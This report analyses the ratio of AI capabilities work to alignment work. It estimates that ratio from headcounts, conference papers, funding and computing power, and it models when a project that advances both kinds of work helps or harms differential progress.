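# The ratio of capabilities work to alignment work, and whether an academic alignment field can replace capabilities research

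## What is the ratio of capabilities to alignment work, and what is claimed about it?

The ratio of capabilities to alignment work compares the effort spent making AI systems able to do more with the effort spent making them do what people intend. Capabilities work is far larger. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, which drew on more than 100 contributors from companies, universities, governments and civil society. People who worry about advanced AI disagree about how to respond. Some favor joining alignment work, and others favor trying to reduce capabilities work. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, a post on an effective altruism forum, Gavin Leech (2020) briefly raised the possibility that a large academic alignment field might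 replace some capabilities research.

### What the terms cover

Capabilities work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems able to do more, or to do it more cheaply. An example is changing a language model's training so that it can write longer programs. Alignment work is research meant to make AI systems, including ones more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. An example is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer a person's goals from their behaviour, so that nobody has to write the goals down.

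AI safety includes alignment as well as robustness, evaluation, misuse prevention and governance. For example, an "uplift study" measures how much a model adds to what a would-be attacker could do alone. This is safety work, but most people would not call it alignment, because the study doesn't change the model.

The ratio itself, R, is capabilities work divided by alignment work:

R = C/S

The unit can be people, papers or money, as long as the person counting says which. A higher R means relatively less alignment work.

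Some work is hard to classify as either capabilities or alignment. Leech's example is robustness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines a robust system as one that keeps behaving as intended across a broad range of circumstances, including unfamiliar inputs and inputs designed to make it fail. Leech observed that if noise reliably breaks a system, that is both a safety problem and a capabilities problem. A commenter under his post had faced this problem in hospital radiology clinics. The commenter's team had to develop extra AI models to check that each image showed the right body part in the right orientation before the main model ran. Nobody can sell a scan reader that fails on rotated scans, so the fix both protects patients and improves the product.

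How one classifies such work can change the ratio a great deal. Suppose a field has 10,000 people doing capabilities work and 100 doing alignment work, so that R is 100. If 900 of the 10,000 are robustness researchers, and a second person counts them as alignment researchers instead, R falls to 9,100 divided by 1,000, or about 9.

Researchers also define "alignment" differently. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the word only for a system that is "trying" to behave as its developer intends. Such a system can still fail because it lacks the ability, and it can be dangerous if the developer wants something dangerous. Casper and Mindermann use a looser definition that covers intended behaviour, goals and values. They note that current work tends to emphasise behaviour. It does so because scientists still mostly do not know what coherent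 goals, if any, today's systems have.

R is hard to compute when "alignment" is used in its loosest sense. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a concept on which an AI is aligned if it does what we want it to do. Aligning a system then amounts to making it better at executing tasks, which also describes capabilities work. Tests used to score alignment also largely track a model's general capabilities and the computing power used to train it, according to *Safetywashing* (2024). If the same work counts as both capabilities and alignment, the ratio means very little. That is a good reason to keep the narrower definition above, which classifies research by its purpose, even though purposes can be mixed and people can misreport them.

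"AI safety" is similarly ambiguous. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) distinguishes safety engineers, who have long experience in assuring real autonomous systems, from a newer community concerned with smarter-than-human AI. Leech was writing for the newer community, and the ratio seemed important to him because of how that community thinks about priorities.

### Neglectedness, and average against marginal impact

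The main such habit is to look for neglected problems. Neglectedness is how little effort a problem already receives, and people use it as a sign that further effort will achieve more. A widely used version comes from 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, by an organisation that gives career advice. It breaks the good that one more person or dollar does into factors to be multiplied together:

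- Scale: how much good would come from solving the whole problem?
- Solvability: what fraction of the problem would a doubling of effort solve?
- Neglectedness: how much effort does the problem receive already?

The third factor matters because of diminishing returns. People take the best opportunities first, so those who arrive later are left with less valuable ones. 80,000 Hours thinks returns most likely diminish logarithmically, which means each doubling of effort produces about the same amount of progress.

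For example, suppose one researcher starts a field, and each doubling of its headcount solves another 5% of the problem. With 100 people, the field has solved about 33% of the problem, so the average impact is about 0.33 percentage points per person. The marginal impact, which is what the next person adds, is only about 0.07 points. With 10,000 people, the field has solved about 66%, the average impact is about 0.0066 points, and the marginal impact is about 0.0007. A hundredfold increase in headcount has therefore cut the marginal impact by a factor of about 100.

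Someone choosing a career needs the marginal figure, because the average can be very misleading. Mass immunisation of children has been one of the most effective global health measures, but governments and large foundations already fund it, so 80,000 Hours considers it less likely to be a top opportunity for a future donor.

Neglectedness is only a rough guide. A problem may receive little effort because it is very hard. 80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing, a problem of enormous scale whose causes few institutes study, partly because many scientists believe they can do little about it. Effort is also hard to count, because people working on something else may be solving the problem by accident. Leech's post was mostly about this second difficulty. He quoted estimates that had persuaded him to work on AI safety, including one from 80,000 Hours in 2017 that fewer than 100 people in the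 world were working on it, and argued that these estimates left out a lot of relevant academic research.

Neglectedness differs from the ratio, R. The 80,000 Hours calculation includes the effort that goes into solving the problem, S, but not capabilities work, C. On neglectedness alone, an alignment field of 100 people is equally promising whether 1,000 or 100,000 people are building more capable systems. Anyone who thinks R should affect how promising alignment work is needs a further reason why the amount of capabilities work matters.

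### Differential progress

The usual reason is differential progress, the idea of advancing protective research faster than the research that creates the danger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an early version, which he called differential technological development, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He starts from the premise that if a feasible technology has large commercial potential, it is probably impossible to prevent people from developing it. Bans can be broken, and for some technologies a single breach could be fatal. But he argues that people can affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in which order, so they should try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of others. For example, he suggests promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons.

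Bostrom did not list AI among the technologies to slow down, which is odd given how people have used the idea since. He thought humanity would eventually have to face the dangers of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and that getting it early was desirable because it could help with other threats, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's book chapter *Intelligence Explosion*, available as a preprint by the end of March 2012, widened Bostrom's idea from technologies to knowledge in general and named it differential intellectual progress. *Differential intellectual progress*, an encyclopedia entry on the Alignment Forum, quotes their view that within AI research, work on safety problems should outpace work on capability problems, so that the first superhuman AIs are safe.

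The entry also argues that the balance matters because building a safe and very capable AI requires knowing how to make it both capable and safe, while building an unsafe one requires only knowing how to make it capable. Capability research alone therefore makes unsafe AI possible sooner than safe AI. The entry concludes that most progress in the field raises the risk, since most of the research is about capability.

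C matters in this argument because every advance in capabilities shortens the time in which alignment researchers can catch up. The argument assumes that learning how to make a system capable doesn't also teach much about how to make it safe. Robustness is a difficult case for this assumption, because engineers who want a working product will do some of that research regardless of safety concerns. The argument is also about progress, while R measures effort, and a hundred people working on one side may make much more progress than a hundred on the other.

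### Leech's closing remark

Leech estimated that academics in neighbouring areas contribute to AI safety on at least the same order as the people who work on it deliberately. He thought this probably should not make AI safety a lower priority, because even with these academics counted, the field is extremely small relative to investment in capabilities and highly neglected relative to its importance. He called the ratio of capabilities to alignment work "a key quantity" that he had not really discussed. Reducing capabilities investment seemed to him "prohibitively hard", but he described a large and credible academic field of alignment as "one way to replace some work on capabilities".

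These few lines hold three claims, and the sections that follow test all of them.

The first claim is that the ratio matters for priorities. Leech relies on it when he keeps AI safety near the top of his list because the field is small, by which he partly means small relative to capabilities work. He does not say how R should affect the ranking, or whether someone who already knows S learns anything more from R.

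He also claims that cutting capabilities investment is prohibitively hard. This goes further than Bostrom's similar premise that people probably cannot prevent a lucrative technology altogether. In the same passage, Bostrom held that people can affect how fast it arrives. A company or government might reduce or delay its capabilities spending without stopping the technology for good, so the difficulty of a complete ban is only weak evidence that a reduction would be hard.

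Leech asserted, without arguing for it, that an academic field of alignment can replace some capabilities work. His post does give reasons to expect the field to grow. Universities have senior researchers who can train juniors, access to government-scale funding, and a tendency to follow whatever leading researchers take up. In his experience, junior academics were also much more favourable to alignment than senior ones. These are reasons to expect more alignment work (S), but they don't show that the amount of capabilities work (C) would be smaller as a result. One commenter suspected that most mainstream academic AI research is either neutral between the two or favours capabilities.

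"Displacement" is the capabilities work that does not happen because a person or grant went to alignment instead. This is what Leech means by "replace". From here on, "replacement" means an employer hiring someone else into the vacated capabilities post, which cancels part of the displacement.

The ratio does not distinguish between these cases. In the earlier example, 10,000 people work on capabilities and 100 on alignment, so R is 100. If 100 people join alignment from a field such as pure mathematics, R falls to 50 and capabilities work continues as before. If they instead leave capabilities jobs that stay empty, R falls to 49.5 and some capabilities work is displaced. If employers refill all those jobs, R is 50 again and no capabilities work is displaced.

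Even in the favourable case, the alignment field doubles while capabilities work shrinks by only 1%. Cutting capabilities work by a tenth this way would require 1,000 people to move without being replaced, and alignment would grow to eleven times its original size. Leech's remark therefore depends heavily on the word "large".

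## How large is the ratio today?

Estimates of R range from about 7 to more than 300. The low figure comes from counting papers on generative AI from leading companies and universities, using a broad definition of safety. The high figures come from dividing the number of people in machine learning by the few hundred who work at dedicated safety organisations. Nearly all of these estimates count AI safety work as a whole, because few people have tried to count alignment work separately. This makes R look lower than it would if only alignment work were counted.

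### People

According to a public headcount from September 2025, there were about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety research and 500 in non-technical safety work such as policy and advocacy. (Two people working half-time make one full-time equivalent.) The same source's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

The compiler searched the web for AI safety organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then guessed how many people worked full time on safety at each one from its team page, LinkedIn profiles and output. The technical list has about 70 organisations, including the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, Google DeepMind with 30 and OpenAI with 15.

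A curve fitted to the technical figures gives growth of 21% a year, but the method assigns each organisation its 2025 headcount in every year since its founding, which inflates the early figures and makes growth look slower than it was. For example, it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which is far too many. Doubling from 300 to 600 in three years would mean growth of 26% a year, but some of that increase comes from finding organisations that the 2022 count missed.

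People who knew the organisations disputed several entries. The list counts 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The count of 25 for Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence may be too high, since someone there thought that perhaps a quarter of the listed staff worked on the relevant topics. Critics also noticed that many Chinese groups were missing.

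The bigger problem is that the list covers only organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. It leaves out a university researcher who splits the week between benchmarks and new alignment methods, and most of the people who adjust commercial models after their initial training so that they follow instructions. A separate survey of the field in late 2025 includes a guess that more than 500 full-time equivalents at AI companies do this work. Adding them would nearly double the technical total. They are hard to classify for the same reason as the robustness work discussed earlier, since a model that follows instructions better is also a better product.

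Capabilities researchers are even harder to count. A 2023 estimate put the ratio at 300 to 1 by comparing a guess of 100,000 machine-learning researchers worldwide with the 300 technical safety researchers in the 2022 count. The only evidence for the 100,000 was that 30,000 people had attended the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2021. The estimate also counts every machine-learning researcher as a capabilities researcher, including those who apply standard methods to crop yields.

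Both numbers behind that figure have since grown, so it is unclear whether the ratio of people has improved or worsened since 2022. With 600 technical safety researchers and the same 100,000, R would be about 170. However, one reader of the 2025 headcount inferred that capabilities work was growing by 30–40% a year. The reader noted that OpenAI had grown from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000, and that the yearly number of machine-learning papers had been doubling every two years. At 30% a year, 100,000 researchers in 2022 would have become about 220,000 by 2025, and R would be about 370.

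Staff numbers within a single company give a ratio without an estimate of worldwide totals. In 2023, about 7 of OpenAI's roughly 400 people were on its scalable alignment team, or 1 in 57. By the 2025 headcount, the figure would be 15 out of about 3,000, or 1 in 200. This is weak evidence that the share fell, because the two figures use different criteria and many of the 3,000 sell or support products. Headcounts also leave out the capabilities and alignment research that AI agents now do.

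### Papers

Papers are easier to count than people because databases already list them. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), gives the broadest count. It found about 45,000 articles related to AI safety released between 2018 and 2023, or about 2% of all AI research, which makes R about 49. Safety research grew by 312% over the period, but AI research as a whole also grew. Semafor reported the same 2% share from an earlier ETO study.

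ETO notes that there is no agreed standard for what counts as AI safety research, so it wrote its own definition and trained a model to find articles that fit. It made the definition very broad to include security and related concerns. The count omits unpublished research and articles published only in Chinese.

A broad definition of safety lowers R, but the capabilities side of the ratio is defined even more broadly. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, which covers 2019 to 2024, reports that articles on AI in medicine alone make up roughly 10% of English-language AI research. A paper that uses an existing method to find tumours does little to make the most advanced systems more capable. If only half of all AI articles were capabilities work, R would be about 25.

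The average safety article in ETO's data had 28 citations, against 16 for the average AI article. At 2% of articles, safety work would therefore receive about 3.5% of citations, for an R of about 28. If citations are a fair sign of influence, the gap between the two efforts is smaller than the gap in article counts, though a paper can also be cited because it is useful to capabilities researchers.

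A narrower count covers the three main machine-learning conferences, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS. They accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. A language model classified 2,328 of these papers (4.2%) as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which would mean R fell from about 330 to about 11.

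This count is the strongest evidence that the ratio is falling somewhere, because it uses the same method every year, but it has three weaknesses. The classifier sees only titles and abstracts, so its labels depend on how authors describe their work. The other 91.7% of papers include research on fairness and on reducing false statements, which is not capabilities work in the ordinary sense. The count also leaves out workshops, preprints and blog posts, where a good deal of safety research appears.

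In the conference data, R also depends heavily on how S is defined. The 2,328 safety papers include 298 on adversarial robustness and 286 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Another 457 are about alignment training, and 164 are about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems whose output people struggle to judge. If only those last two topics count as alignment and all non-safety papers count as capabilities, R over the whole period rises from 23 to 86. Adding the 657 papers on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, lowers it to about 42.

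In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with full text available had one. Even if the search overlooked some links, most of the growth has come from researchers outside the dedicated organisations. This seems to support Leech's suspicion that headcounts of AI safety leave out a lot of academic work, although these researchers may spend only part of their time on safety.

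The lowest estimate of R comes from a sample of elite institutions. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, with authors at five companies or six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to help identify 1,178 papers on "safety and reliability", leaving 8,261 others and an R of 7. R is 5.6 for the companies alone and 7.7 for the universities.

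This is much lower than ETO's 49 because Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI, where most of the current safety problems are, and at institutions with unusually active safety researchers. Their definition of safety research also covers a product's whole life, so it includes bias, false medical advice and policy research as well as alignment.

Companies keep much of their research private, and are especially likely to do so with a new training method that beats a competitor's, so their publications can't show that they put proportionally more into safety than universities do. The same limit applies to Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, which used a language model to classify the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. The safety share seemed to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and falling at Anthropic,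 the company with the strongest reputation for safety.

Commenters gave good reasons to doubt this. Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate website that Finke's program had not searched. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share. The most serious objection was that the leading companies rarely publish work that improves their best models. If so, counting publications can't show how a company divides its research, and the R of 5.6 above is probably much too low.

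Safety papers can be counted without the missing denominator, but the count alone doesn't give a ratio. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, found 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. They counted a paper if it was on a company's website or if its first author worked at one of the companies. That is between two and three papers a month for the three companies combined.

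Thirty-one of the 80 were about better ways of using human feedback, and 19 were about interpretability. Only one created small examples of misaligned models to study them, and none dealt with how to get safe work out of a model that may be misaligned. Delaney and colleagues warn that companies also withhold some safety research, either because attackers could learn from it or because it also makes models more capable. Both halves of the ratio are therefore undercounted, but companies have stronger commercial reasons to keep capabilities research secret.

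### Money

The safety side of the ratio has grown fastest in funding. The largest philanthropic funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025.

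Other funders add a good deal to this. Manifund, a platform that also makes grants, lists each main funder's giving in its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). The entries sum to about $0.57 billion for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026.

Both totals are rough, partly because some money is counted twice, when one funder gives it to another that then grants it out. Several of the 2026 figures are also hopes more than commitments. Manifund estimates $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation, for instance, but by November the foundation had not published a list of the grants behind that estimate. The $200 million for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. Without those two entries, the 2026 total would be $1.4 billion.

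Only part of this money pays for alignment research. Coefficient Giving has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research, but also $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. But the totals leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams, which could be a lot.

The usual comparison is with large technology companies' spending on data centres and chips, which runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Each $100 billion counted as capabilities spending adds about 54 to R, so counting all of a $500 billion outlay would give an R of about 270.

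That would overstate the ratio, because data centres also run email, online shops and cloud services, and much of the AI hardware runs models for customers. If a fifth of the $500 billion went on developing new models, R would be 54. But this calculation leaves out researchers' salaries, which belong on the capabilities side. Revenue from customers also helps pay for the next model, so someone interested in what drives capabilities work might reasonably count more than the research share.

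Funding can also grow faster than the research it pays for. Safety funding roughly tripled from 2025 to 2026 by Manifund's figures, but there is no headcount evidence that the number of researchers tripled too. Coefficient Giving writes that organisations need time to hire and plan, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. It is also encouraging its grantees to budget for higher salaries, so part of the increase will go to paying the same people more.

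Safety funding may grow much further. In a projection reported by the technology news site TNW, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe put the combined philanthropic assets of the OpenAI Foundation and of Anthropic's founders and employees at about $370 billion. Giving away 10% each year would provide about $37 billion across all causes. If AI safety received a tenth of that, the amount would be twice the 2026 total. But most of this wealth depends on what AI companies are worth, so a fall in their value could cut both safety funding and capabilities spending, and the ratio might hardly change.

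### Computing power, and what companies have promised

Computing power matters separately from money because many alignment experiments need large models, which researchers can't run without access to chips. Companies seldom disclose how they divide computing power between capabilities and alignment work. Most of what the public knows comes from a promise OpenAI made in 2023.

OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and gave it four years to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the effort. Less than a year later, both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team. About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips, and that it never received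 close to 20% of that compute.

According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received around 1–2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. If everything else counted as capabilities work, R would be between 49 and 99. The true figure is lower because some of the remaining computing power served customers or supported other safety work at the company.

OpenAI's promise was never quite clear. Quartz reports one person's complaint that the company had not settled whether the team would get 20% each year for four years or 5% a year. If the rest went to capabilities, R would be 4 in the first case and 19 in the second. The words "to date" also tie the promise to a fixed quantity of hardware. If a company doubles its computing power every year, 20% of the original amount is only 5% of the total two years later. OpenAI has since said that it upholds the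 commitment, which it describes as covering safety work across the whole company. The reports of 1–2% concern a single team, so they don't directly contradict this, but OpenAI has not published figures that would let outsiders check its claim.

In 2024 Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for a much higher share for safety, a third of AI research budgets. If the other two thirds went to capabilities, R would be 2. None of the measurements above is close to that. Even on Strauss and colleagues' broad definition, safety made up only an eighth of papers. A budget share is also hard to verify. A company could get much closer to a third by counting the people who train its models to follow instructions as safety staff, without changing anyone's work.

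### How the unit and the definition change R

The table sets the main estimates side by side. Each treats everything outside the safety column as capabilities work unless it says otherwise.

| Unit | What counts as capabilities | What counts as safety or alignment | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2022–23 | 100,000 machine-learning researchers (a guess) | 300 technical safety researchers | about 330, usually rounded to 300 |
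| People, 2025 | 220,000 researchers, if the guess grew by 30% a year | 600 technical safety researchers | about 370 |
| People, 2025 | The same 220,000 | 1,100 people, including policy and advocacy | 200 |
| Papers, 2018–23 (ETO) | All other AI research | Safety, very broadly defined | 49 |
| Conference papers, 2019–26 | All non-safety papers | Alignment training and scalable oversight | 86 |
| Conference papers, 2019–26 | All non-safety papers | All AI safety | 23 |
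| Conference papers, 2026 only | All non-safety papers | All AI safety | 11 |
| Papers at 11 institutions, 2020–25 (Strauss and colleagues) | Other generative AI research | Safety and reliability, including bias and policy | 7 |
| Money, 2026 | Each $100 billion of spending | $1.85 billion in grants (Manifund) | 54 |
| Computing power at OpenAI | The rest of the company's computing power | The Superalignment team's reported 1–2% | 49–99 |

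The conference papers are the best guide to whether academic attention is moving towards safety, because someone has applied the same method to every year since 2019. They are a poor guide to how many people a newcomer would be joining. The headcount of dedicated organisations is more useful for that, although it misses many part-time contributors. The grant total is more helpful to a donor wondering whether others will fund a project, and the data-centre figures are of little use for that purpose.

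Computing power is the right measure of whether a company gives its alignment researchers the means to do their work. Judging differential progress would also require knowing how the companies that build the most advanced systems divide their researchers and research budgets between capabilities and alignment. The companies have this information but mostly don't publish it.

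## How does the ratio change the value of one more researcher?

Even a rough value of R is enough to work out how far one person can move it. Since R = C/S, small changes in the two efforts change R by

dR/R = dC/C − dS/S

where dC is the change in capabilities work and dS is the change in alignment work. The percentage change in R is the percentage change in C minus the percentage change in S. Cutting C by 1% therefore does about as much as raising S by 1%, and halving C does exactly as much as doubling S.

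Equal percentages can mean very different numbers of people. Suppose 50,000 people do capabilities work and 1,000 do alignment work, so R is 50. One more alignment researcher lowers R to about 49.95, a fall of 0.1%. One fewer capabilities researcher lowers it to 49.999, a fall of 0.002%. Adding the alignment researcher therefore lowers R about 50 times as much, and this factor is approximately equal to R. A policy that removed 500 people from capabilities work would lower R about as much as adding ten alignment researchers.

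This is why, in the earlier example of 100 people joining alignment, R fell almost as far when they came from pure mathematics as when they came from capabilities jobs that stayed unfilled.

The 0.1% doesn't depend on C, because one more alignment researcher lowers R by about 1/S whether 5,000 or 500,000 people work on capabilities. This is what *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* calls neglectedness, the percentage by which each extra dollar or hour increases the resources going to a problem. Knowing S is therefore enough to calculate the percentage by which a pure alignment researcher lowers R. Comparing alignment work with cuts to capabilities work still requires R, as does judging how much leakage an alignment project can have before it stops lowering R.

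### Effort and progress

The formula describes effort, and progress may not be proportional to effort. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. In the baseline these get 50%, 5% and 45%, so R, measured in computing power, is 10. The speed of capability research is proportional to the square root of the computing power it uses, so halving its share slows it to about 71% of its former speed.

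More generally, suppose capabilities progress grows as C^α and alignment progress as S^β. The proportional change in the ratio of capabilities progress to alignment progress is then α dC/C − β dS/S. If α and β are equal, halving C still lowers the ratio as much as doubling S. If α is one half and β is 1, doubling S halves the ratio, but halving C lowers it by only 29%. The square root in Gan's model is an assumption about computing power, and progress may scale differently with the number of people.

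Gan's model also gives customers a share, which R doesn't include. The company can double its safety share by taking five percentage points from either customers or capability research. Taking them from customers lowers R from 10 to 5 without slowing capability research. Taking them from capability research lowers R to 4.5 and slows that research by about 5%. The slowdown gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but it also delays better models for customers and prolongs exposure to the models already in use.

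In Gan's main scenario, catastrophe has a 75% probability if nothing changes. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts this to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that could also slow capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. This suggests that raising S can achieve nearly all of the reduction, though the probabilities are assumptions of the scenario, not measurements. The conclusion also depends on how the company uses its computing power. If more than about 64% goes to research, taking computing power for safety from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers. Gan notes that, according to one leading company's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers.

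### Projects that produce both kinds of progress

So far we have assumed that the extra researcher produces only alignment progress, but many alignment projects also produce some capabilities progress. For example, a method for seeing what happens inside a model might expose deception and also show engineers how to design a better model. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "relative progress problem", because such work can set back differential progress. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) raise the same concern in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

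*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* argues that most techniques help both alignment and capabilities, so they should be judged by how much they help each rather than sorted into two groups. Suppose a project adds *a* units of alignment progress and *g* units of capabilities progress, and call g/a the project's own ratio. The break-even ratio is the value of g/a at which a project does as much harm as good. People have proposed different ways to find that value, and the answers can differ by a factor of hundreds.

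In *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects* (2015), Gooen and Shovelain assume that the world needs G more units of research to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that could do every intellectual task a human can. It needs F more units to learn how to make such an AI friendly, meaning that it would have values people favour. In their model, the AI will be friendly if researchers complete the F units first and unfriendly if they complete the G units first.

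Gooen and Shovelain call F/G the friendliness ratio. A project helps only if its leakage ratio, the amount of AGI research it produces per unit of friendliness research, is at most G/F. In one of their examples, F is 2,000 and G is 200, so the limit is 0.1. A rat simulation with a leakage ratio of 0.17 is above that limit, and a mathematics paper with a ratio of 0.09 is below it.

In this report's terms, the leakage ratio is the project's own ratio, g/a. G/F is the value R would need from now on for researchers to reach both thresholds at the same time. In the example, G/F is 0.1, or ten units of alignment progress for every unit of capabilities progress. A project passes if it completes a larger fraction of the remaining alignment work than of the remaining capabilities work.

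Gooen and Shovelain then ask how much alignment work a single organisation would have to do to make sure the AI is friendly. Its yearly alignment output plus everyone else's must exceed F/G times the total yearly capabilities output. Suppose everyone else produces 50 units of capabilities and one unit of alignment a year. With F/G at 10, the organisation must produce more than 499 units of alignment a year, plus ten more for every unit of capabilities it leaks. Gooen and Shovelain call the numbers in their own example "a bit depressing".

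They don't claim to know F or G. One commenter expected that researchers could reduce alignment to a capabilities problem, and that this would take less work than building AGI. If so, F would be smaller than G, and a project could leak more than one unit of capabilities for each unit of alignment and still pass.

In a later forum model, things go well if R, the ratio C/S, is less than some constant k. A mixed project that adds g to C and a to S changes R to (C + g)/(S + a). This lowers R whenever g/a is less than C/S, so a project helps if its own ratio is lower than the world's current ratio.

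That is a much easier test. If the world puts 3% of its AI effort into safety, R is 97/3, or about 32. A project that is half safety and half capabilities has a ratio of 1 and passes easily. Even a project that is 96% capabilities would pass, because 96/4 is 24. The post concluded that a typical safety researcher should worry less about leakage and more about how much safety research they produce. It made an exception for work that might start a new line of dangerous research, since *g* could then be enormous.

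A commenter elsewhere reached the same rule while thinking about when to publish a paper. The commenter assumes that AI arrives once capabilities research reaches a threshold, and that the AI is aligned only if alignment research has reached its own threshold by then. The researcher doesn't know the thresholds but knows roughly the ratio of the world's capabilities research to its alignment research. If alignment needs far more research than the world will produce, the outcome is bad with or without the paper, and if it needs far less, the outcome is good either way. The paper matters only when the required ratio is close to the world's R, and then publishing helps if g/a is less than R.

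### Why the break-even points differ

The disagreement comes from comparing a project with different things, and a little algebra shows when this matters. Suppose alignment needs F more units and advances by F' units a year, while capabilities need G more units and advance by G' a year. Alignment will be ready in F/F' years and AGI will arrive in G/G' years. The time margin is

margin = G/G' − F/F'

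and a positive margin means that alignment is ready first. A project brings alignment forward by a/F' years and AGI forward by g/G' years. It widens the margin if a/F' is greater than g/G', or equivalently if

g/a < G'/F'

G'/F' is the world's current R, measured in progress. This is the rule from the two forum models. F and G have dropped out, so the amount of work remaining does not affect whether a project gains time.

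Gooen and Shovelain's rule, g/a < G/F, tests whether a project leaves the remaining work better balanced. If a project fails the test, later research has to make up the difference. The two rules give the same answer when G/F equals G'/F', or equivalently when F/F' equals G/G', which means alignment and AGI are due at the same time. The rules therefore agree in the cases that matter, because a single project can change the outcome only when the two dates are close.

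The table shows three invented cases. In each, capabilities need 200 more units to reach AGI and advance by 50 units a year, so AGI arrives in four years.

| Case | Alignment units still needed | Alignment units per year | Alignment ready in | Break-even g/a, current output | Break-even g/a, remaining work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard and output stays as it is | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 years | 50 | 0.1 |
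| Alignment is easy and output stays as it is | 4 | 1 | 4 years | 50 | 50 |
| Alignment is hard and alignment output rises 500-fold | 2,000 | 500 | 4 years | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Suppose a project adds one unit each of capabilities and alignment work. If alignment is hard and output stays at its current level, the project brings alignment forward by a year and AGI forward by about a week. It passes the current-output test and fails the remaining-work test, but this makes no practical difference because AGI still arrives nearly 2,000 years before alignment is solved.

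If alignment is easy, the same project is extremely valuable, because alignment is ready after three years and AGI still takes almost four. If alignment is hard but the world has started producing 500 units a year, the project is harmful. It brings alignment forward by less than a day and AGI forward by a week, so AGI arrives first.

How much leakage a researcher should accept therefore depends on how the world might come close to a tie. Someone who thinks R will stay near 50, and that alignment might be fairly easy, can accept a lot of leakage. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard, and that success would require a huge shift towards alignment research, should be much stricter. A reader of the later forum model argued similarly that if the world would respond to danger by moving heavily into safety, researchers should be more careful about contributing to capabilities now.

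The measurements in the previous section don't show a shift nearly that large. Even the lowest estimate of R, about 7, is 70 times the required ratio of 0.1. But the measurements do suggest that R is falling in some places, which matters because the rules so far assume constant rates.

When the rates of capabilities and alignment work change over time, the break-even point is the value of R just before AGI arrives. Leaked capabilities progress makes AGI arrive sooner, so we lose the alignment work that researchers would have done in the last days or months. Suppose R is 50 today and will be 5 at the end. A project that leaks ten units of capabilities work for each unit of alignment work does more harm than good, because we lose two units of later alignment work for each unit gained. Judged by today's R, the same project would look beneficial. The steep fall in R among conference papers suggests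 that such a change is possible, so anyone using today's R should leave a wide safety margin.

### How much a mixed project is worth

Passing the test means only that a project does more good than harm. If R* is the break-even ratio, the project's net value, in units of alignment progress, is

a − g/R*

With R* at 50, a project that adds one unit each of alignment and capabilities work is worth 0.98 units, so leakage reduces its value by only 2%. With R* at 0.1, the same project is worth −9 units. Disagreement about the break-even point can therefore matter far more than disagreement about the quality of the project's alignment research.

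The formula also shows why the projects with the best ratios aren't always the most valuable. Suppose one project adds ten units of alignment and ten of capabilities, while another adds one unit of alignment and no capabilities. If R* is 50, the first project is worth 9.8 units and the second is worth 1.

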